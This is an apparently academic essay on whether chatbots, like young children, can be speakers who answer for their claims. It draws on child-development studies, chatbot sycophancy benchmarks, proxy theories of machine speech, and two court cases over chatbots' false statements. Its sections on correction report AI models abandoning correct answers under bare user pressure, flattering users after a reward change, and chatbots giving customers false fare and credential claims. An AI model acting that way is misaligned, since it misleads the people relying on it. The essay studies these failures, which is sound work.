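In legal terms, a nine-year-old witness is answerable for her testimony but not accountable for it. Lawyers may ask how she knows what she says she saw, and challenge her if she contradicts herself, but the state can't fine her for lying. The court doesn't treat this as a reason to refuse her evidence. It still expects her to tell the truth, and the judge will normally tell her how important that is.

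Butlin and Viebahn could fairly reply that they don't mean fines when they talk about sanctions. The jury can still disbelieve the girl, which may be very bad for her if she is telling the truth about someone who hurt her. So the law doesn't provide an example of a speaker whom nobody can sanction, but it does show that people can have good reasons to question a speaker and rely on her answers while thinking it wrong to punish her.

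The law on whether a witness must understand the norm has also changed. From 1933 until the early 1990s, a young child could give unsworn evidence in a criminal trial only if the court was satisfied that she understood the duty to tell the truth. Under the present test, she need only be able to follow the questions and answer them intelligibly.

### Treating children as responsible in advance

Parents ask toddlers "Are you sure?" and tell them not to make things up, long before a court would hear them as witnesses. This seems a little unfair, since toddlers can't yet do what their parents ask. P. F. Strawson gave a well-known defence of such treatment in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He contrasts the attitudes of people who take part in a relationship, such as gratitude and resentment, with the detached attitude of someone who has to manage or treat another person. He thinks parents can't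 settle for either, because their child is increasingly, but not yet fully, capable of ordinary human relationships. Their attitude has to keep shifting from detachment towards participation, as "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances".

Victoria McGeer argues in *Scaffolding Agency* (2019) that when people hold someone responsible, they show that they expect that person to be able to meet a standard, and this expectation helps the person become able to meet it. Adults may also need other people's reactions to stay responsible, but children need more of this scaffolding.

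Clark's transcripts show how this might work with assertion. Meredith, aged 18 months, says "band-aid" to a visiting researcher, who asks where it is and whether she has hurt herself. Meredith only repeats "band-aid". Then her mother comes in and asks who gave it to her. Meredith says "nurse", and when the researcher asks where the nurse put it, she says "arm". Her mother knew what had happened, so she could ask a question Meredith could answer. With this help, Meredith fills in the details when asked, as people expect of someone who has made a claim.

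The same may be true of credibility. A father who tells his three-year-old "I don't believe you, there's chocolate on your chin" is partly teaching her that she can lose his trust. If adults treated a child's word as open to doubt only once she was sensitive to her credibility, it is hard to see how she would ever become sensitive to it. Butlin and Viebahn can accept this, because treating a child as an asserter to help her become one doesn't make her one already.

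The approach can work only on someone who has the relevant potential. Trusting a thermometer, for example, does not make it more accurate. The approach can also backfire, as it seems to have done with the children who heard that they had a reputation for being smart. It is also hard to tell how much it achieves, since nearly all parents treat their children this way to some extent, and the children would be maturing anyway.

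### Which test at which age

The table sets out the youngest ages at which the main studies found each ability.

| Age | Ability | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Takes up corrections of wording (Chouinard and Clark) | Five children, and errors of language instead of false claims |
| 3 | Blames the speaker for a false statement (Rakoczy and Tomasello) | A third of the children never did, and the later study of predictions was less clear |
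| 4 | Tells good reasons for changing her mind from bad ones (Schleihauf and colleagues) | Measures belief, not whether the child takes back what she told others |
| 5 | Behaves better when another child is watching (Engelmann and colleagues) | Concerns stealing and sharing, not credibility |

On this evidence, children begin to pass the test of responsiveness at about four, at least in simple tasks. Two-year-olds pass only the easier version that Williams and Bayne describe, in which a child learns from what an adult tells her. The age at which children become sanctionable is harder to determine. Toddlers have interests that disbelief can harm, and five-year-olds care about some kinds of reputation, but these experiments don't show when a child starts to notice that people have stopped believing her. Most of the children were German or American, and children elsewhere may learn to handle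 disagreement with adults at a different age.

A more direct experiment would let a child make a few mistakes when telling another child where some toys are, until he stops following her directions. The researchers could then see whether she looks more carefully before directing him again, and whether she does the same with a new child who has no reason to doubt her.

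## How chatbots respond to correction

Experiments like this are much easier to run on a chatbot than on a child. Researchers can correct a model thousands of times and replay the same conversation with one sentence changed. Most of their tests measure whether models stick to their answers or give in. Fewer check whether a model takes back what it said or revises its other claims to fit the correction.

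### Giving way to pressure

The best evidence on recent models comes from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model played the user, sending five messages and reacting to the chatbot's replies. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the chatbot tells him that the delay doesn't prove this. The chatbot should keep its view if he replies only "I need you to take my side", but change it if he produces a verified message in which the colleague admits holding back work to make the team late.

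On average, the models gave in to pressure alone in 33% of the 390 conversations designed to bring out sycophancy, with rates for individual models ranging from 14% to 46%. The scoring found no case of a model refusing to update on good evidence. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

A chatbot that always gave way would also have a perfect record on evidence, because the colleague's confession is what the team lead was hoping for. Evidence that contradicted the user's hopes would be a harder test. The 33% figure probably overstates how often these models give way in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each slot in the test and, if a particular DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the one it failed.

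When a *system prompt* (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) told the models to put accuracy first, they gave in to pressure in 5% of the conversations instead of 33%. They still always updated on good evidence, so the prompt doesn't seem to have made them stubborn. The models could apparently tell pressure from evidence but by default often didn't act on the difference, which in Fischer and Ravizza's terms means that their receptivity was better than their reactivity.

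The prompt also made some of the chatbots colder. In a separate set of 110 conversations testing how well a chatbot acknowledges users' feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a second prompt that asked for both warmth and accuracy, and tried it on four models. It avoided the coldness and cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, though less than the first prompt did.

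### Room to think

*Room to Reconsider* tested much smaller models, but it measured repairs and losses on the same questions. Four open models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad exam) or ARC (school science questions). The user then said, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write a reply of limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), before choosing again.

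| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers given up | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
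| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

If we count a challenge to a wrong answer as sound, Qwen3-4B's discrimination between sound and unsound challenges on MMLU rises from about 4 points to about 30 when it has room to finish its reasoning. The user gives no reason for doubting the answer, so the gain must come from working through the question again, much as the station clerk checks the departure board a second time. A test that cuts the reply short makes such a model seem able only to stick to its answer or give in.

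The paper also reports an attempt to stop the caving by changing the internal state of Qwen3-4B. Adding a fixed pattern, in the direction typical of cases where the model had stood by a right answer, cut the share of right answers it gave up from 6.1% to zero. But it also cut the share of wrong answers the model repaired from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning first. When it gave full replies, the difference between repaired and unrepaired answers no longer helped predict which right answers it would abandon, so repairing wrong answers and abandoning right ones seem to become separate tendencies once a model can reason.

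Even when thinking in long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. Instructing it not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, possibly because the model is small or because that trial allowed only 96 tokens.

### When a change of answer counts as sycophancy

The reported rate of sycophancy also depends on whether researchers count changes from a wrong answer to a right one, which many people would call learning. SycEval, a 2025 test by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, challenged models on mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. *PARROT* (2025) summarises the results as an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, with most of the changes being from a wrong answer to a right one.

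Pulipaka and colleagues reran the test on 400 questions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When they used GPT-4o to grade the answers, as SycEval had done, they found that the strongest rebuttal produced a change in 93 cases. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers, the number fell to 40. Using their own scoring method, which looked at the whole exchange, they found no fault in 20 of these 40, and they checked those 20 by hand. In nine, the model had corrected a mistake. In the other 11, it had kept its right answer, but the grader had marked a change of wording as an error.

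A chatbot that changes a wrong answer to a right one may still have responded poorly to correction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, describes how a language model writes the rebuttals. The model argues for a wrong answer if the chatbot's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong, using invented support in both cases. A chatbot that switches to the right answer because it trusts the invented support is right by luck, whereas one that reworks the problem and finds its own mistake has responded well. Both get the same score, and only their reasoning, or a second test with an equally convincing false citation, could distinguish them.

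### How far a correction should move a speaker

A chatbot can also accept the right corrections but give them the wrong weight. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured this in a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B. They asked it which of two figures was a city's latitude, then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. They had made up the other model, so they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy.

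Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should now be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63.

The model should be less confident but stay with A. But when Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In the example, its confidence in A would then fall by 0.43 instead of 0.17, to 0.37, and it would switch to B. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence by about the right amount.

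Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect, raising Gemma's confidence by about 0.2. Opposing advice changed its answer 85% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. The two errors, overreacting to criticism and overvaluing its earlier answer, partly cancelled out. With its answer visible, Gemma was only slightly too confident after opposing advice, so it looked like a speaker who weighs corrections fairly well. GPT-4o and an early reasoning model, o1-preview, were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

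Chatbots sometimes can't use the corrections they are given. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After each wrong attempt, a second model that knew the right answer explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models improved quickly at first and then levelled off. On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, even the best stayed 15 to 25 points below the score they would have reached if they had used all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues also had a model classify the mistakes that Claude 3.7 never fixed. Depending on the test and the version of Claude, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude hadn't incorporated it.

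Some of this "resistance" may be an inability to use the correction. A student who accepts that her proof is wrong but can't find a correct one isn't resisting her teacher. The multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance, because crossing out an option after being told it is wrong takes no mathematics. The models still often went back to the same one or two options, and their initial confidence didn't explain it. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the distinction between refusing a correction and being unable to use it still matters for newer tests.

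### Taking back an answer

In all these tests, someone else challenges the answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) instead studied whether models take back a mistake without being asked. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the same model contradicted when asked a separate question, such as where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue writing after the name to see whether it would correct itself.

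The three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, took back at most 26% of these answers. One model took back only 1.5% on a set of questions that named a celebrity's lesser-known parent and asked for the celebrity. Between 77% and 99% of the answers the models took back were wrong, so their retractions were mostly sound.

To find out why the models retracted so few wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to estimate whether the model was treating a statement as true. The probe was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. The models seem to have failed to retract wrong answers mainly because they were treating them as true at that moment. Yang and Jia confirmed this by changing the internal state. Pushing it towards "false" made the models retract more than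 70% of all their answers, correct and incorrect, while pushing it towards "true" made them retract almost none.

Icard and colleagues' duty of persistent honesty applies only to a speaker who no longer believes what she said. If we take the probe's reading as a rough stand-in for belief, these models' silence does not violate that duty. They are more like someone at a quiz who is at fault for not checking her answer. She names the wrong politician, but would realise her mistake if anyone asked where Clinton was born.

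Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which matters because many chatbots now reason before they reply. These models often write something like "Wait, no" while working towards an answer, but revising a draft isn't retraction in the ordinary sense, since nobody has yet relied on the draft. A better test would let a chatbot give a wrong answer, then a few messages later show it a document that happens to contain the right one, and see whether it brings up its mistake unprompted.

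A model can also apologise without revising its answer, or revise it without saying so. In *Room to Reconsider*, OLMo-2-7B opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but kept four fifths of its right answers. *Performance without understanding* (Pütz and Esposito, 2024) reports the reverse in an older exchange with GPT-3.5. The user wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke", and the chatbot offered sympathy about the violin. When the user mentioned small pieces of glass, it gave sensible advice about the broken bottle without acknowledging that it had misunderstood. In a more complicated exchange, a user might not notice that the chatbot had changed its interpretation.

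### Following a correction through

Most of these tests end when the model gives its final answer, so they can't show whether it also changes the claims that depended on its earlier answer. Pütz and Esposito's violin example suggests how this can go wrong. In another version of the exchange, the user wrote that "the other thing broke". GPT-3.5 apologised and replied that it sounded as if a bottle had been dropped. It had corrected what broke but no longer treated the violin as what fell. When the user worded the correction slightly differently, it got both right. Pütz and Esposito conclude that its successes were accidental. That is a lot to infer from a few exchanges, but a speaker who had understood the correction wouldn't depend so much on its wording.

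Yang and Jia's results suggest another reason why corrections may not spread. The model names Clinton when asked for someone born in New York, but in a separate conversation it gives a different birthplace for her. If a model's claims about one person already conflict, correcting one needn't affect the others.

The evidence about changes to a model's parameters is more systematic. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues made about 5,000 changes to facts that models had learned and checked whether related facts changed too. For example, a model that has just learned that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also be able to say that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. Methods that altered the parameters often failed at this, and stating the new fact in the context window worked best. So, at least for these older models, a correction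 made in conversation could change more related claims than one made to the parameters, though it wouldn't last as long.

### Judging what someone else may assert

Three-year-olds criticise a puppet's false statement, but there is no good evidence that children that young can weigh reasons against their own beliefs. In their October 2026 study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models can judge other speakers. Most of the 12 models could tell that a speaker, Robin, may read out a sentence she doesn't believe but can't sensibly assert it. In the second half of the study, they tested whether the models work this out from what Robin knows and believes.

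Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and had each model rate how likely Robin was to say various things in each. Separately, they gave the models one of Robin's sentences and asked how likely it was that she was in each situation. A model that understands the sentence by thinking about the speaker should trace it only to situations in which it would expect her to say it, but the models often traced it to others as well. With reasoning turned on, the four families of models traced Moore's odd sentence to 27% to 58% of the situations in which, by their own ratings, Robin wouldn't say it. Every family did this more often with reasoning than without.

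In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it looks dangerous and she believes it is unsafe. Nearly all the models answered that she could say it isn't safe. The belief norm allows this, but the justification norm doesn't, because her evidence supports the opposite claim. Most of the models also answered that she could not say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is". Yet when several of these models were given a sentence of that kind, they attributed it to a speaker in exactly Robin's position.

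When the models had no context, they rejected the sentence in 70% of their written reasoning traces by naming Moore's paradox or citing the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, they mostly gave it another reading in their traces, such as an inner conflict. They did not work out in any trace what Robin could assert from her evidence and belief. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

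The researchers concluded that the models learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The mismatch between the two sets of ratings supports this conclusion better than the models' recall of the rule does, because people recall rules too. A driver who stops at a red light because she remembers that she must can still understand the rule. It would help to know how consistent people's ratings are on the same task.

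The study doesn't show whether the models apply the norm to themselves, because they were judging Robin and weren't asked to make a claim and then defend or withdraw it. A model could be poor at explaining what Robin may say and still drop its own unsupported claims, or the reverse. Yang and Jia's three models did tend to retract what they were treating as false, as the belief norm would lead one to expect. But a model could do this without grasping any norm, just as the self-recalibrating thermometer stops giving bad readings without grasping one.

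### Whether the correction lasts

After a user corrects "Sydney" to "Canberra", a chatbot may well answer "Sydney" again in a new conversation. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes this as evidence that the chatbot never really revised anything.

1. The correction becomes part of the text that the model is working from, which makes "Canberra" a more likely continuation.
2. When the conversation is reset, that text is gone and the model is exactly as it was.
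3. It may therefore make the same mistake again.
4. A speaker who had genuinely revised the claim would not.
5. So the chatbot adjusted its replies to one conversation without revising anything.

The fourth step seems too strong. A man whose brain injury prevents him from forming new memories might think his appointment is on Tuesday. His wife says it is on Thursday, he checks the letter and agrees, and half an hour later he says Tuesday again. Most people would say that he changed his mind and then forgot. Leighton could answer that the man, unlike the chatbot, recognised the mistake as his own at the time. That may be so, but then the two differ in this recognition, and the fresh conversation shows only that the correction didn't last.

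The argument also relies on the boundary between one conversation and the next, which matters less to how the model works than it does to the user. Pütz and Esposito explain that the chatbot starts afresh at every turn. The software gives the model the whole conversation so far, and the model produces the next reply from it. So even within one conversation, "Canberra" carries over from one reply to the next only because the software includes the word in what it sends the model each time.

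Memory features, now common in chatbots, do much the same across conversations. They save notes or search earlier chats, and add the resulting text to the context window. Leighton replies that "retrieval is not ownership," meaning that the saved text influences the next reply, but the system doesn't treat it as a commitment it has to keep consistent with everything else it says. He can consistently say the same about text from earlier in the same conversation. But if he does, his real objection isn't that chatbots forget corrections, since one that remembered them all still wouldn't satisfy him.

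One of Kumaran and colleagues' experiments bears on whether models treat earlier answers as their own. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and then in some trials replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time but changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't merely copying what it saw. Still, it kept the planted answer in about a quarter of those trials. A person whose notes had been altered might do this too, but rarely on such an easy question.

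Memory can also preserve bad corrections, so a lasting correction is an improvement only if the chatbot weighed it properly first. If the user had insisted on Sydney and the chatbot had saved that, it might give her the wrong answer for months. Pulipaka and colleagues mention a separate test, PersistBench, for sycophancy caused by stored memories.

Continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it receives new information, would be a more direct answer to Leighton. A model that learned "Canberra" this way would give the right answer in a new conversation without a note to remind it. In their review of earlier work, Jiang and colleagues describe the main difficulties: new information can overwrite old, and although a few targeted changes to a model may succeed, making many will damage its answers to unrelated questions.

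Developers also have to decide whose corrections a model should learn from. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it, after users got it to post abuse. If users' corrections can change how a chatbot responds to everyone, the developer has to check them first. Because the developer then helps judge which corrections to accept, the model's lasting improvement is weaker evidence that the chatbot itself responds well to reasons.

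### Correcting a conversation, a model or a product

The word "chatbot" covers several things that people can correct separately.

| What changes | How | Who gets the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | A user types the correction | That user, until the conversation ends |
| The user's saved memory | The software stores the correction | That user, in later conversations too |
| The model | The developer changes its parameters | Everyone who uses that version of the model |
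| The product | The company changes the system prompt, the search tools or the model behind the name | Everyone who uses the product |

A correction at one level can leave the others unchanged. If a company gives its chatbot an atlas to consult, users who ask for Australia's capital will get "Canberra", even though the model would still output "Sydney" without it. A developer can also fix the model while a user's saved memory still produces the old answer.

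On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the usual model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

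Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that something about it was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks, and it went ahead with the release.

A thumbs-down is a kind of correction without a stated reason. One user presses it because the chatbot got a date wrong, and another because it told him that his business plan won't work. A developer who trains a model to avoid both reactions equally treats sound and unsound corrections alike, as Ada does when she gives way to everyone. The episode is a real example of what *The Polite Liar* warns about, but OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed on their own.

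OpenAI's staff, not GPT-4o, weighed the complaints and decided that they were justified. The company first changed the system prompt to limit the damage and then restored an earlier version of the model.

### Which of them is the speaker

If responding to correction is what matters, the best candidate for the speaker is the chatbot as it runs in a single conversation, because that is where someone makes a claim, hears an objection, and defends or withdraws the claim. The model as a set of parameters is a poor candidate, because it may be telling one user that Australia's capital is Sydney and another that it is Canberra at the same moment, and it is hard to say which answer it ought to defend. The product has a name and a history, but its makers usually change it without reference to any particular user's objection.

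Unlike responsiveness to correction, credibility belongs to the product rather than to the chatbot in a single conversation. A user who gets a wrong answer from ChatGPT on Monday trusts the product less on Tuesday, but the chatbot that could have answered her objection existed only in Monday's conversation. A person both responds to correction and has credibility to lose. A chatbot could respond well to correction while people track the credibility of the product it belongs to, without any single thing both responding to correction and having credibility to lose.

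A chatbot's memory narrows the gap for a single user. If the chatbot has a record of a mistake that made her trust it less, she can ask it about that mistake the next day.

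## Who answers when the speaker cannot be sanctioned

If people can't sanction a chatbot, they may still be able to sanction the company behind it. A company has money and customers to lose, and users already track the credibility of its product. On the *proxy* view, a chatbot speaks on behalf of a person or organisation, called the *principal*, who answers for what the chatbot says. If that is right, it matters much less that a chatbot has nothing to lose, because the principal is the real asserter and does have something to lose.

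### A child sent to buy flour

The idea goes back to *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013), which introduces it with an example. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the exact price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to deal with the shop, but she doesn't need an adult's general competence. If anyone asks why she bought whole wheat, Bart is the one to answer.

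Nickel had in mind the route planners and automatic hospital reports of the time. He argues that such systems really compose messages. Google Maps, for example, can produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps nobody had ever thought through. But it can't vouch for those directions, and Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold the system accountable for them. He therefore splits the speaker's role in two. The machine supplies the words, and a person or company, if anyone, takes responsibility for them. Nickel also thinks that a machine's speech can be insincere, because its designers can deliberately make it break the norm set by its function. A navigation system's function is to state the fastest route, so its directions would be insincere if a coffee chain paid the engineers to make it send drivers past the chain's shops instead.

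However, Nickel says that Bart is responsible "so long as Lisa did her job adequately". Suppose Lisa tells the shopkeeper, without asking her father, that he will pay tomorrow. Bart may have to settle the bill, but people would ask Lisa why she said it, and most eight-year-olds could tell them. The errand doesn't show who answers when a proxy makes a mistake and can't explain it, which is the difficult case for chatbots. Nickel did foresee this problem. He imagines an airline whose automatic ticket seller fails to apply a price rise. The airline then claims the sales aren't binding because they don't reflect the company's intentions. He thought legal and institutional norms would have to settle part of the question.

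### Speaking within someone else's commitments

*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) explains how one party can perform a speech act for another. A spokeswoman can announce that the city council approves the money for a new bus station, even if she voted against it, because she has the authority to speak for the council and keeps within its commitments. She isn't approving anything herself. An organisation can have such commitments before anyone puts them into words. If a state taxes income at 6%, it is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, and the tax collector's letter only activates that commitment.

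Green and Michel then replace the official with a machine. Their Traffic I photographs speeding cars and posts fines to the drivers. It conveys information, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because it is too simple to have aims of its own. Their imaginary RobotCop questions drivers at the roadside, considers their circumstances, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel hold that RobotCop can assert and warn on the police department's behalf, even if it isn't conscious, as long as it stays within the department's commitments.

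Chirag Arora's version, as Williams and Bayne describe it, is broader and counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. This makes some sense, because a railway that hangs a clock in a station in a way vouches for the time. But if a thermometer can be a proxy, we learn almost nothing about a chatbot by calling it one, though we do learn about the people behind it.

### When nobody stands behind the words

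Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot often has no clear principal. Following Ori Freiman, they point out that nobody composes its replies. By contrast, a railway chose the words "Please mind the gap", and your brother wrote the text message that Siri reads out to you. Green and Michel's account, like Arora's, works only where someone has endorsed the machine's outputs in advance. A police department might do that for a machine that issues fines. It is much less plausible that a company has endorsed everything its chatbot will say on subjects ranging from tax to a user's marriage.

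The objection seems right about general-purpose chatbots. A defender could compare the company to the publisher of an encyclopedia, who vouches for articles that the directors have never read. But the publisher pays editors to check each article before anyone sees it, whereas chatbot companies commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong. The objection is weaker against a chatbot that a business puts on its own website to deal with customers, since the business is the obvious principal.

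Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem that affects even those chatbots. Someone who reads out another person's statement word for word asserts nothing. A press officer who has to answer unexpected questions makes assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can sanction her if they are unwarranted. Williams and Bayne add that if a chatbot resembles the person reading aloud, the proxy view overlooks most of what makes chatbots seem like speakers. If it resembles the press officer, it has to meet the conditions that the proxy view was meant to let it avoid.

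This dilemma may assume too much about discretion. The press officer makes assertions of her own partly because she is a person, and people can assert things whether or not they have a job, so other proxies with some discretion may not do the same. When RobotCop chooses a fine over a warning, it may commit the department to the fine without making any claim about what the department believes. Its discretion then helps determine what the department says but doesn't make RobotCop a second speaker. On this view the chatbot itself asserts nothing, so Williams and Bayne's complaint stands, but someone who mainly wants to know who must answer for a false statement can accept that.

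### What a speaker owes to one listener

Löhr thinks a problem remains even when a company is made to answer for its chatbot. A *responsibility gap* exists when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but nobody is a proper target. In an example by Andreas Matthias, a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this. Critics reply that some such cases are simply accidents. Löhr argues that chatbots create a *speech act responsibility gap*, which is harder to dismiss because an assertion creates a duty to a particular listener, and somebody must have that duty.

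Löhr accepts the proxy view for shopping. If his imaginary learning assistant, Alexa 2.0, orders chocolate but socks arrive, Amazon has to put it right. He then argues from a different case, in which Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't. The manual warned that it would make mistakes for a year or so while it learned about its owner, and Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with it.

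1. Alexa told its owner something false, so someone owes her an apology or an excuse.
2. Amazon sold a device that works as described, and it had no control over this particular mistake.
3. So Amazon doesn't owe her the apology.
4. Nor does any other person.
5. So either Alexa owes it or nobody does.

The proxy theorist can question the first two steps together by arguing that there is no gap in responsibility, whether or not the warning in the manual excuses Amazon. A friend who says "I'm hopeless with times, but I think the film starts at eight" owes you less than one who says flatly that it starts at eight. Likewise, if the warning is enough to excuse Amazon, the owner should also have known from it not to treat what Alexa says as a firm claim, so she is owed very little. If Alexa's confident manner gives her reason to rely on it despite the warning, Amazon is responsible for making it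 sound so confident.

The second step also demands too much control. A shop answers for what its assistants tell customers, even though it can't predict every sentence. It matters little that Amazon can't find out why Alexa said what it did, because defending a sentence doesn't require explaining how a machine produced it. If Alexa gives the wrong start time for a film, Amazon's staff can look up the right one and admit the mistake. They can owe this to one particular customer, just as an airline owes a seat to the person who bought the ticket.

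Löhr's case is stronger when the mistake comes from what the device has learned about its owner. In one of his examples, Alexa gives its owner the time of a film in Hong Kong when she is already back in Amsterdam. If Alexa had learned to do this during her long stay in Hong Kong, Amazon would have little to apologise for. But it still seems more natural to call this an accident than a wrong Alexa has done her. Löhr could point out that she will complain to Alexa anyway, but people also talk to dolls and satnavs, and it isn't obvious that they mean it literally.

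### Speakers in a game of make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that users often only make believe that a chatbot is speaking, and that its text is a prop, like a doll that stands in for a baby. Mallory thinks the text has no literal meaning, which Stone and Stojnić would deny, but that people can still learn from it. Similarly, someone who is told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where a real town is.

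Mallory's evidence includes a famous story about ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of how easily a program could cause delusion. Mallory replies that if she had believed ELIZA was a person, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

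On this view, correcting a chatbot is usually part of a game of make-believe, and outside the game nobody has asserted anything. The company may still be to blame for the chatbot's errors. Similarly, if a map that draws Italy as a boot wrongly puts Crotone on the heel, the mapmaker is to blame, even though the boot is make-believe.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots on a level with calculators. Mallory does compare the two, and says newer chatbots are more convincing in the way that modern video-game characters are more convincing than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance, not just in appearance. The experiments on correction partly support them, because a model that reworks a problem and finds its own mistake when a user doubts its answer does something a calculator can't. But Mallory could accept that the software does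 this and still deny that it speaks. He also limits his theory to the chatbots of 2023 and allows that later ones might be real speakers.

Make-believe fits some conversations better than others. Mallory concedes that some people are mistaken about what they are talking to. Others know it is a chatbot but take its answer as the company's word, and they don't seem to be pretending. Two of the disputes decided so far concern answers of this kind.

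### Two companies in court

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada later refused a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

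Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

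On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany decided a similar case. A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose managing directors are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When someone asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it said yes, although neither had qualified as one. When asked more questions, it gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and had drawn only on website texts that didn't contain the mistake.

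The court rejected this defence. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. One of the court's reasons was that the company had easily stopped the false answers once the association complained, so it must have had enough control. The court ordered the company not to repeat them or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros each time. The order is against the company, though DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors themselves as liable. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the order wasn't yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal.

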